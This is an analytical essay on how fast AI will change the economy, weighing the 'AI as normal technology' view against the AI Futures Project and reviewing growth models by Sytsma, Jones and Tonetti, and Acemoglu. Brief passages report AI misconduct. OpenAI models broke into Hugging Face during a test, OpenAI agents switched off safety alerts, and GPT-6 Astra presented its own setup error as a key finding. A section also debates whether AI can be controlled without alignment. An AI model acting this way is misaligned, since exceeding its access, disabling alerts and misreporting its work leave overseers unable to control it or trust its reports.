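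The argument about invention is stronger. Jack Clark believes AI may soon be able to develop its own successor. In Import AI's *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026), he compares this to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head without any outside technology. He says no technology of this class has ever existed. A steam engine, for example, couldn't design a better steam engine, though it could pump water out of the mine that supplied its coal.

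In 2017 Perez accepted that the move from replacing muscle to replacing brainpower was a real break, but she dated it to the computer revolution, not to AI. She suggested that her first four surges might belong to one machine age and the fifth to another, and thought it was too early to tell how important the break would be. Her dating is a strong reply to the claim that AI was the first technology to mechanise mental work, but a weaker one to the claim about deciding and inventing, since a payroll program from the 1970s only applied rules that people had written.

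Kishtainy doubts that self-improving machines would make the past irrelevant. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who devised tests for whether growth was about to become unlimited and found that most of the conditions were far from being met. Much of the economy is physical, so AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers to take it over completely. This is a good reason to doubt that growth will explode, but an AI system that invented its own successor would still break the pattern that Clark describes, even if it couldn't cut hair.

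The main difficulty for critics who say AI breaks the pattern of past technological revolutions is that it hasn't fully done so yet. AI agents already prove theorems and do some AI research, but people still direct much of that research and correct its mistakes.

### What depends on the date

Part of this disagreement is about facts. Economists can repeat the patent study with newer data to see whether young companies still matter as much. Time will also show whether AI systems can develop better AI systems without people. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the project's members call this their biggest disagreement with the normal technology view.

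No experiment could show whether the 1970s and the 2020s belong to the same period. Two historians could agree about every patent and company and still disagree about when one period ended and the next began. They could also use several comparisons at once. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) treats AI as an extension of fifty years of computing, as a general-purpose technology like those of the Industrial Revolution, and as a global risk like nuclear technology.

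The choice of dates still matters because people use it to choose precedents. Perez argues that if a second machine age has only just begun, the only comparable period is England around 1800, which offers few lessons. If the fifth surge is at its turning point, policymakers can also learn from the 1840s, the 1890s and the 1930s. She wants governments to restrain financial speculation, regulate the known harms of digital platforms and make environmentally and socially useful investment more profitable. But early in a surge, governments have tended to step back and let investors pay for experiments, so someone who thought a sixth surge had just begun could use her theory to argue for leaving AI companies alone.

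What governments did early in past surges may not have been wise, so it is a poor argument for doing the same with AI. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* points out that death rates rose in Britain's industrial towns, especially among children, before better sanitation helped bring them down. Kishtainy thinks a new revolution may be under way and still wants governments to guide it. Farrell and Shalizi call for social scientists and computer scientists to work out together how AI is affecting existing institutions.

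In *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, Hinton (2025) says that AI is perhaps comparable to the Industrial Revolution but is happening much faster. He also calls for urgent international research into how people can coexist with "beings that are smarter than us", and suggests building AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. Steam engines raised no question of coexistence, so if Hinton is right about such beings, the better comparison may be the appearance of a new and smarter species, which has no precedent in written history.

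## Why powerful AI might change society slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the technology keeps improving quickly. Some people adopted their "normal technology" view because they were disappointed by GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025. In a guide to their argument published that year in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discouraged this reasoning. They wrote that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view.

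"AI as Normal Technology" claims that the benefits and harms of AI arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to a changed society.

### From a model to a changed society

The chain comes from the theory of how innovations spread. In an example from Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion in two, because individuals can pick up a tool long before organisations and laws adapt to it. When Narayanan presented the Knight First Amendment Institute essay at a World Bank conference, he gave each of the four stages its own measure and its own "speed limits", or obstacles that slow it.

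| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Capable models are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

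Researchers' habit of following the crowd limits progress in AI methods. They neglected neural networks for decades, and for most of the past ten years they have relied on one design, the transformer, despite its known weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. This is the weakest of the limits, since a field can focus on one idea and still get a great deal out of it. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold no matter how much research on methods sped up.

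The gap between what a model can do and what it does every time holds products back. A model can pass the bar exam, but that doesn't show it can do a lawyer's daily work. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes a test called ShellBench, in which researchers gave agents personal errands involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, and ran each task three times under identical conditions. Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school in 79.5 percent of cases.

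Some products also have to learn through real-world use. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because developers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing repeatedly. Language models are also still weak at learning from experience, according to a test based on a complex board game in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

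People learn new habits slowly when they first adopt a technology. OpenAI offered ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for almost a year before GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically. During that time, less than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Safety concerns also slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used a transformer.

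The last stage, adaptation, is the least predictable because it often requires many people to agree. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electricity, but each owner could make that decision alone. Modernizing American air traffic control requires wider agreement, and the system still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

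### Limits outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement in their original essay because it would mostly speed up the work on methods. This surprised critics who consider it the most important question. In their guide, they explain that an AI system can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. It might propose a new drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to give it to volunteers and wait for the results. The same goes for economic policy, where the experiments involve whole populations. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and shouldn't.

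This is also why they separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, but they can cross an ocean in a few hours because they have aircraft, airports and air traffic controllers. On this view, tools and institutions made people powerful, and AI is another tool that adds to human power. A very intelligent machine without access to money, equipment or authority would have little power.

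The argument works well for drug trials, but less well for anything that happens inside a computer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while they were taking a test. Nobody had deployed them to do this and no customer had adopted them, so the harm came from the development stage, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as relatively safe. Companies can also remove some of the outside limits on an agent by giving it a bank account or a password. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

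### The case for faster change

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published the most detailed reply to the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer it point by point because they thought the two sides started from rival worldviews and would talk past each other. But they respond to several of its objections in their guide, and their general position implies answers to the rest.

Critics object that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful adopters, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital takes months to buy a sepsis program, but a doctor can open ChatGPT between patients. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It adds that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed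 forces, since AI companies can use their own models for research without anyone's permission.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access to a technology isn't the same as diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The gap between 12 and 76 percent suggests that survey results depend heavily on how clinical use is defined. Their reply barely addresses the point about AI companies and armies, and the original essay leaves out military AI.

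Another objection is based on driverless cars, which took two decades to build. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the AI Futures Project concludes that the delay came from the number of examples the software needed, which better AI could reduce. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles wasn't convinced. Learners steer correctly without anyone explaining the odd movements involved, which suggested to the reader that they reuse physical skills they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that faster learning would still leave the obstacles in the outside world. That seems right when the delay comes from waiting for results, as in a trial that follows patients for five years, but wrong when it comes from collecting examples.

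The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the speed of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over more of it gradually, with no single moment at which recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees, but argues that gradual change can still be steep, just as each point on Mount Everest is only slightly higher than the one next to it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025 that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement and that they kept discovering more research problems in the way. AI agents have taken on much more research since then, so that reply needs updating more than any other.

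Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea of superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person, by arguing that nobody can rank all minds on a single scale. The AI Futures Project responds that size is hard to define too. Whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person depends on the measure, but a jumbo jet is bigger on any sensible one. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor still call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and say that power is what matters. The comparisons are a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but they don't settle whether a superintelligent machine would gain power.

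The critics also doubt that people could control very capable AI merely by monitoring it and restricting its access. People securing ordinary software can assume that a spam filter isn't secretly working for the spammers. An intelligence agency can't assume that about its staff, so it has to consider their loyalty as well as limit their access. The AI Futures Project thinks advanced AI will be more like the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that control without alignment is possible and doesn't look especially hard. The OpenAI agents that switched off safety alerts in October 2026 are evidence that it is harder than they suggest, though OpenAI did eventually find out.

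Finally, the AI Futures Project objects to setting a risk aside because it is speculative or distant. In early March 2020, people who relied on past experience doubted that the new coronavirus would cause a disaster, while those who extrapolated its growth were alarmed. Acting on the best guess would have been wiser than waiting for certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, by which they mean building institutions that can cope with surprises instead of relying on specific predictions. They point out that almost nobody foresaw that some chatbot users would develop "AI psychosis", while the widely predicted manipulation of elections hadn't materialised by 2025. The pandemic supports both sides, since spare hospital beds and early action each left countries better off.

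### Agents that do the adopting

A more difficult objection is that AI could speed up its own adoption. A reader of AI as Normal Technology asked what happens if AI reduces the organisational bottlenecks on which the paper's prediction of slow change depends. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks AI is easy to fit into existing jobs because it is so general and in some ways so much like a person. A lawyer can hand it work much as they would to a new paralegal. The project adds that later, more capable systems might help to retrofit factories and get officials to cut red tape.

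OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work directly with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the programme as a sign that AI companies have accepted the hard work of building products and getting people to use them. But AI agents are getting better at much of what those engineers do, such as connecting databases, adapting software and answering users' questions. If they keep improving, one of the slow stages would speed up too.

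Narayanan and Kapoor would say that earlier waves of technology have already sped up many of the steps that AI can help with, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation and other outside constraints. An AI agent might draft a new rule for air traffic control overnight, but it couldn't make airlines, controllers and politicians agree on it. In law and science, competition can also cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, neither is better off and the judge has more to read.

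So AI agents will probably shorten delays caused by a lack of skilled labour much more than delays caused by conflicting interests. Even this limited change could be risky, because competition might push companies to drop human checks, as Gwern expected. Another reader, writing from Argentina, noted that the argument assumes capable regulators, working courts and organisations with time to adapt. Slow institutions offer little protection where these are missing.

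The German-speaking reader also asked what could refute the thesis if fast and slow diffusion, and large and small harms, can all count as normal. This is a fair worry about the broad framework, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe as almost a tautology for people who share it. But they have also made narrower claims. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. They also made two predictions about what AI won't be able to do.

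### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Computers could far surpass people at chess because it rewards enormous amounts of calculation, but elections depend partly on chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the best human forecasters are already close to the limit that chance sets.

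The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting is a good example but sees no reason to set the limit of accuracy at the present human level. In 1980, an observer might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters, who did better, and the forecasting site Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never thought human ability was fixed. They say it improves with better polls, training and tools, including AI, so progress in AI can help humans as well as machines. That is true, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the best available AI, a machine working alone has to beat people who have the same machine. The original wording, which allowed only simple tools, gives a fairer test.

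On that test, the prediction about forecasting still held in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well people and language models predict events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025, superforecasters had an error score of 0.081 and the best language model had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around November 2026, with a margin of error extending more than a year past that date. The models of 2026 are much stronger than those tested in 2025, so the 2025 result doesn't show who is ahead now. Even if models matched superforecasters, they would not have the clear lead that Narayanan and Kapoor ruled out.

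The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to them. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people earned money for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. The persuader was either a person, who was paid for succeeding, or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was more persuasive than the human persuaders, including when its advice cost the quiz takers money. This weakens the prediction but does not refute it, because the human persuaders were motivated amateurs, not trained negotiators or fraudsters, and losing a small bonus is very different from being talked out of one's savings.

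### Use, revenue and jobs

Adoption figures can support either side, partly because they measure different things. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. But people used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider hours of use the better measure. They add that computers were expensive, while anyone could try a chatbot for free.

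The AI Futures Project objects that hours of use can also be a misleading measure, because most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it transformed shopping. It also expected the hours spent using AI to rise quickly. The 2024 figures predate the agents that now work for hours at a time, so they are weak evidence about use in late 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. Those were the curious early users, and a year later the total had apparently only doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor also explain well why the change feels so fast. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to save up for a computer, and often learned to use it at work or at a friend's house first. Now a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and people have to keep deciding whether to use it,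 even if they usually decide not to.

Their critics suggested that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people might be what they pay for it, and revenue figures support the critics. Anthropic took in 17 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. Its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144 to about 47 percent, which is still very fast. Few companies would pay such sums for something their staff ignored. But spending on AI comes before any gain in productivity and doesn't guarantee one.

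The spending is also uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two leading models, and predicts that the gap between industries will widen. Its benchmark covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. If that prediction is right, AI could change a few industries very quickly while most people's jobs stay much the same.

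Evidence on young workers is mixed. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

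On balance, these studies fit gradual change better than sudden upheaval, since employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners without dismissing large numbers of staff. But a 19 percent gap is large given that the technology reached the public less than four years earlier. It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused, as the Canadian figures suggest.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can grade, which may make AI look more capable than it is. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than the best-known forecasts imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests had projected. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's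 distinction between capability and reliability. However, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October, so the growth looks slow only when compared with very steep forecasts.

In February 2026, Epoch AI began testing AI models on its own staff's work, starting with tasks from one researcher, Anson Ho. The models failed all of them. One task was to rebuild an interactive web page for a complex economic model, and Claude Code produced a page that worked but was full of errors. Ho gave AI a 10 percent chance of succeeding on its first try by the end of 2026 and a 50 percent chance by late 2027, according to Epoch AI.

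The October round was larger. Six models received 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of new studies (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The graders used the standards Epoch applies to its staff, so a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

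Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't put AI 65 percent of the way to replacing them, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Both models produced work that a manager would have sent back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had seen many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

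Newer models again fell short of Epoch's standard in the November round. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so models with similar benchmark results can differ greatly in how well they do a job. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to stick with their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

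These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is a gap between models and useful products. Someone has to find and fix the mistakes in work that is 82 percent right, and that can take long enough to cancel much of the time saved. The rise in the top score from 65 to 82 percent within weeks supports their critics, though one new model on a small set of tasks is weak evidence of a trend.

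The quick adoption of AI for a simpler task, basic chart-making, is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. Hong and colleagues removed this task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work. Adoption followed almost as soon as a model was good enough, without a new law or a redesigned office. A hospital would probably have taken much longer, since Epoch is a small organisation full of people who study AI, but the AI companies whose pace most worries the critics are much more like Epoch.

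## What changes when AI counts as labour

Growth economists can frame the tool-or-agent question more exactly by asking whether AI counts as equipment that helps workers produce more or as extra workers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that economists have mostly treated AI as a tool that firms add to production, while developers have moved on to building agents. Which view economists choose greatly affects their forecasts, because a rich country can buy more computers every year but not more people.

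Tobias Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, calculates the difference between two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems work without supervision, do tasks at least as well as people, and can multiply. Sytsma presents these worlds as extremes and expects reality to fall between them.

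### One extra term

Both worlds use a standard formula for an economy's output. In Tool World it is:

Y = K^a (A L)^(1−a)

Y is the year's output, K is the stock of physical capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers. A is the level of technology, meaning all the knowledge that lets the same people and machines produce more. The exponent a, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to capital. If a is 1/3, then 1 percent more capital raises output by about a third of 1 percent, and 1 percent more labour raises it by about two thirds of 1 percent.

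The formula for Agent World has one more term:

Y = K^a [A (L + wN)]^(1−a)

N is the number of AI agents, and w is the number of human workers that each agent is worth.

Suppose a is 1/3 and 100 agents join 100 workers, while capital and technology stay the same. If w is 1, the effective workforce doubles to 200 and output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59. Output grows less than the workforce because twice as many workers share the same machines and buildings. If w is 10, the agents do the work of 1,000 people, so the effective workforce is 1,100 and output rises by a factor of 11^(2/3), or 4.95.

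Sytsma uses 0.35 for a and tries values of w from 1 to 10. A w of 10 represents an agent that works around the clock, about four times a normal working week, and gets roughly twice as much done per hour.

### From computers to workers

Agent World keeps growing faster because its economy can make more agents, whereas a fixed number of agents would raise output only once. The number of agents is N = cH, where H is the stock of computing hardware and c is the number of agents that each unit of hardware can run. Sytsma assumes that society spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of its output on this hardware each year and that computing gets 15 percent cheaper each year. At that rate, the same money would buy about 26 times as much hardware in 2045 as in 2025.

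Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, c also rises, to represent agents that help build or improve other agents. With both effects, a given sum would pay for between 36 and 670 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025.

So output pays for hardware, hardware runs agents, and agents produce more output. Human workers don't multiply like this, because in both worlds the population grows by 0.7 percent a year at first and 0.5 percent by 2045, however rich the economy becomes.

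Research has a similar loop. Technology improves when researchers find new ideas, which get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, but their number can't grow much. In Agent World, the agents do research themselves, and each does the work of 1 to 20 people.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma simulated both worlds 1,000 times, with different values for the uncertain quantities each time.

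| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

In the RAND report, Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and the median gap was 2.6 points. In different places, the report describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. Its results table gives 3.55.

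Even the average of 3.55 is a poor guide to a typical run, because a few runs ended with Agent World several orders of magnitude larger. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 would raise the average of 1,000 runs by about 1. Two economies growing at the median rates of 4.6 and 2.0 percent would differ by a factor of only about 1.65 after 20 years.

Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2 percent of runs, when agents were inefficient and hardware was scarce. One likely reason is that the research formula for Agent World leaves out the help that AI tools give to human researchers, so an economy with very few agents loses that help and gets little in return.

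The results depend most on how much computing an agent needs, which Sytsma varies by a factor of 1,000 because there is no direct evidence about it. They also depend on how completely agents take over research. Growth barely improved where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but where they made up over 90 percent, the growth gap exceeded 25 percentage points a year by 2045.

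### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma calls Agent World's lead unsurprising, because Tool World by definition can't grow beyond what its human population allows. Under the same definition, AI affects output only by helping researchers, so a program that halves the time an accountant needs for a tax return adds nothing. That is probably part of why Tool World grows only 0.2 points faster than an economy with no AI.

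The two worlds also differ in more than agency. Sytsma never sets w below 1, while accepting that present systems may be less productive than an average worker. The agents that OpenAI's researchers use choose their own steps, but still failed at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026. The gap of 3.8 points is therefore the value of workers who are cheap, easy to copy and at least as good as people.

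A good enough tool could have the same effect. If better software made each of the 100 workers eleven times as productive, output would also rise by a factor of 4.95. The difference appears later, when people want to double the AI workforce again and someone has to supervise it. If each person can oversee only a limited number of programs, Tool World's expansion stops there. If one person can approve the work of a million programs, as the compliant chief executive might, Tool World could grow almost as fast as Agent World, though it would then be a tool economy mainly in name.

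The most important assumption is the plus sign in L + wN, which makes people and agents perfect substitutes. With enough agents, the economy could then do without people in every job. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that this requires AI to replace labour far more easily than existing estimates suggest. Sytsma also cites studies in which generative AI complemented workers. But all of that evidence comes from machines that could do only part of a job, so it is weaker evidence about a machine that could do the whole job.

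Sytsma also assumes that the agents reliably work for human ends, which OpenAI's incident reports give reason to doubt. Sytsma doesn't estimate this risk, but calculates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP, depending on the planner's attitude to risk, to make up for the growth lost up to 2045. That is a small loss for avoiding even a modest chance of a catastrophe. But making agents able to multiply a year earlier is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP, so governments and companies would have a strong incentive to hurry.

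### When half the work stays human

Many growth economists doubt that AI can take over every task, and they think the remaining tasks could limit the gains from automating the rest. How much they limit those gains depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are no use without right shoes to match. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an unlimited supply of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of others.

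Take an economy of 100 workers spread evenly over many tasks, and suppose AI learns to do half of the tasks in unlimited quantities. If σ is 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y)

where x is the amount of work done on each task that AI can do, and y is the amount done on each task that only people can do. At the start, x and y are both 100, and so is output. When x becomes unlimited, 0.5/x falls to zero and output becomes 1 / (0.5/100), which is 200. Unlimited automation of half the economy has only doubled output.

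In that calculation, the 50 workers whose tasks AI took over have nothing to do. If they move to the human tasks, y doubles to 200 and output rises to 400, four times its starting level.

Under Amdahl's law, if a person's work takes up half the time a task needs, speeding up the rest can at most double the overall speed. Gwern uses this law to explain why companies will want to remove the person. Economists use much the same arithmetic to show how little companies gain until they can do so.

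Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI and argued that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls such tasks weak links. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

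Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for how much automation raises output. If machines can do unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They estimate that software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, and that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, makes up about a third.

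| Tasks that machines do without limit | Gain if σ = 0.25 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (one third) | 14% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of all tasks | 26% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti think 0.3 is a reasonable value for σ, which puts the gain from automating all cognitive work at about 18 percent. That is surprisingly small, but it underestimates the eventual effect because it excludes anything the displaced office workers would produce in other jobs. The table also shows how much the gain depends on σ, which economists can estimate only from past data.

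Another possible reply is that a task can stay human without limiting growth. Jones and Tonetti list professional sport among the jobs that people will probably do for decades, along with rewiring old buildings and caring for people with dementia. A shortage of electricians could slow the construction of data centres, but a shortage of footballers probably would not. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo that distinguishes the tasks that growth depends on from other tasks, and in which AI eventually does all of the first kind.

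Automating the last few research tasks raises output far more than automating the first few. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how much research an economy could do with unlimited computing if AI could do only some research tasks and people moved to the others. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, the limit is four times the human level when AI can do half the tasks, 100 times when it can do 90 percent, and 10,000 times when it can do 99 percent. An economy held back by the tasks AI can't do might therefore see modest gains for a long time and enormous ones as AI takes over the last of them.

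The paper also argues that AI research can't keep speeding up unless AI systems both become cheaper to run and become able to do new tasks. If they only get cheaper, people become the bottleneck. The supply of automated researchers stops growing if running costs stop falling, even if the systems can do new tasks.

### Acemoglu's small number

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, is the best-known advocate of a low estimate. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. He expects companies to find it profitable to automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term. According to *AI Economics* (2026), he assumes that only about one in four of the tasks AI could do would be worth automating after costs.

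Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of capital and labour, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He lowers this to about 0.53 percent because many of the remaining tasks are hard for AI to learn. With 5 percent of tasks affected, a gain of 0.66 percent implies an average saving of about 13 percent on each.

The inputs to Acemoglu's multiplication are easier to dispute than the multiplication itself. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of them and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with Acemoglu's figure of less than 0.1. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated 1.8 points a year from the way people use Claude. *AI Economics* reports that this fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 after Anthropic's analysts allowed for failed tasks and new bottlenecks. Anthropic has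 a commercial interest in a high figure, but even the low end of its range is about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

Acemoglu's method suits a tool that makes existing work a little cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online critique, objects that he sets aside the effects of AI that could matter most, such as those on research.

Acemoglu's answer is that he doesn't expect AI that capable any time soon. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". *Who will actually thrive in the hybrid A.I.-human work force?* (Daniel, 2026) reports that he told a New York Times panel the same month that it was "very unrealistic" to expect agents to do much of the work while people supervise. So he accepts much of what Sytsma says about an economy full of human-level agents, but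 doesn't expect one soon.

### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. An economy growing 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing 20 percent a year doubles in less than four.

Their main argument concerns returns to scale. In Sytsma's formula, doubling the capital and the workforce doubles output if technology stays the same. But a workforce twice as large can also do twice as much research, and everyone can use a new idea at once, so technology improves and output more than doubles. Growth in modern economies doesn't accelerate this way because people don't have more children whenever output rises. They could, however, build more AI workers whenever output rises, so each round of growth would make the next one larger.

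Erdil and Besiroglu add that the AI workforce could expand very quickly, and that automating many tasks quickly would itself raise output sharply. They examine nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and alignment difficulties, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. They still think nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth will happen, partly because land and energy are hard to expand quickly.

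*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model, based on a network of connected fields of innovation, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. That makes the speed of automation at least as important as how much is eventually automated.

### How fast the weak links disappear

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate that speed from history. They find that machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap is 9.5 points. They then simulate one future in which AI continues the general pattern and another in which the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry.

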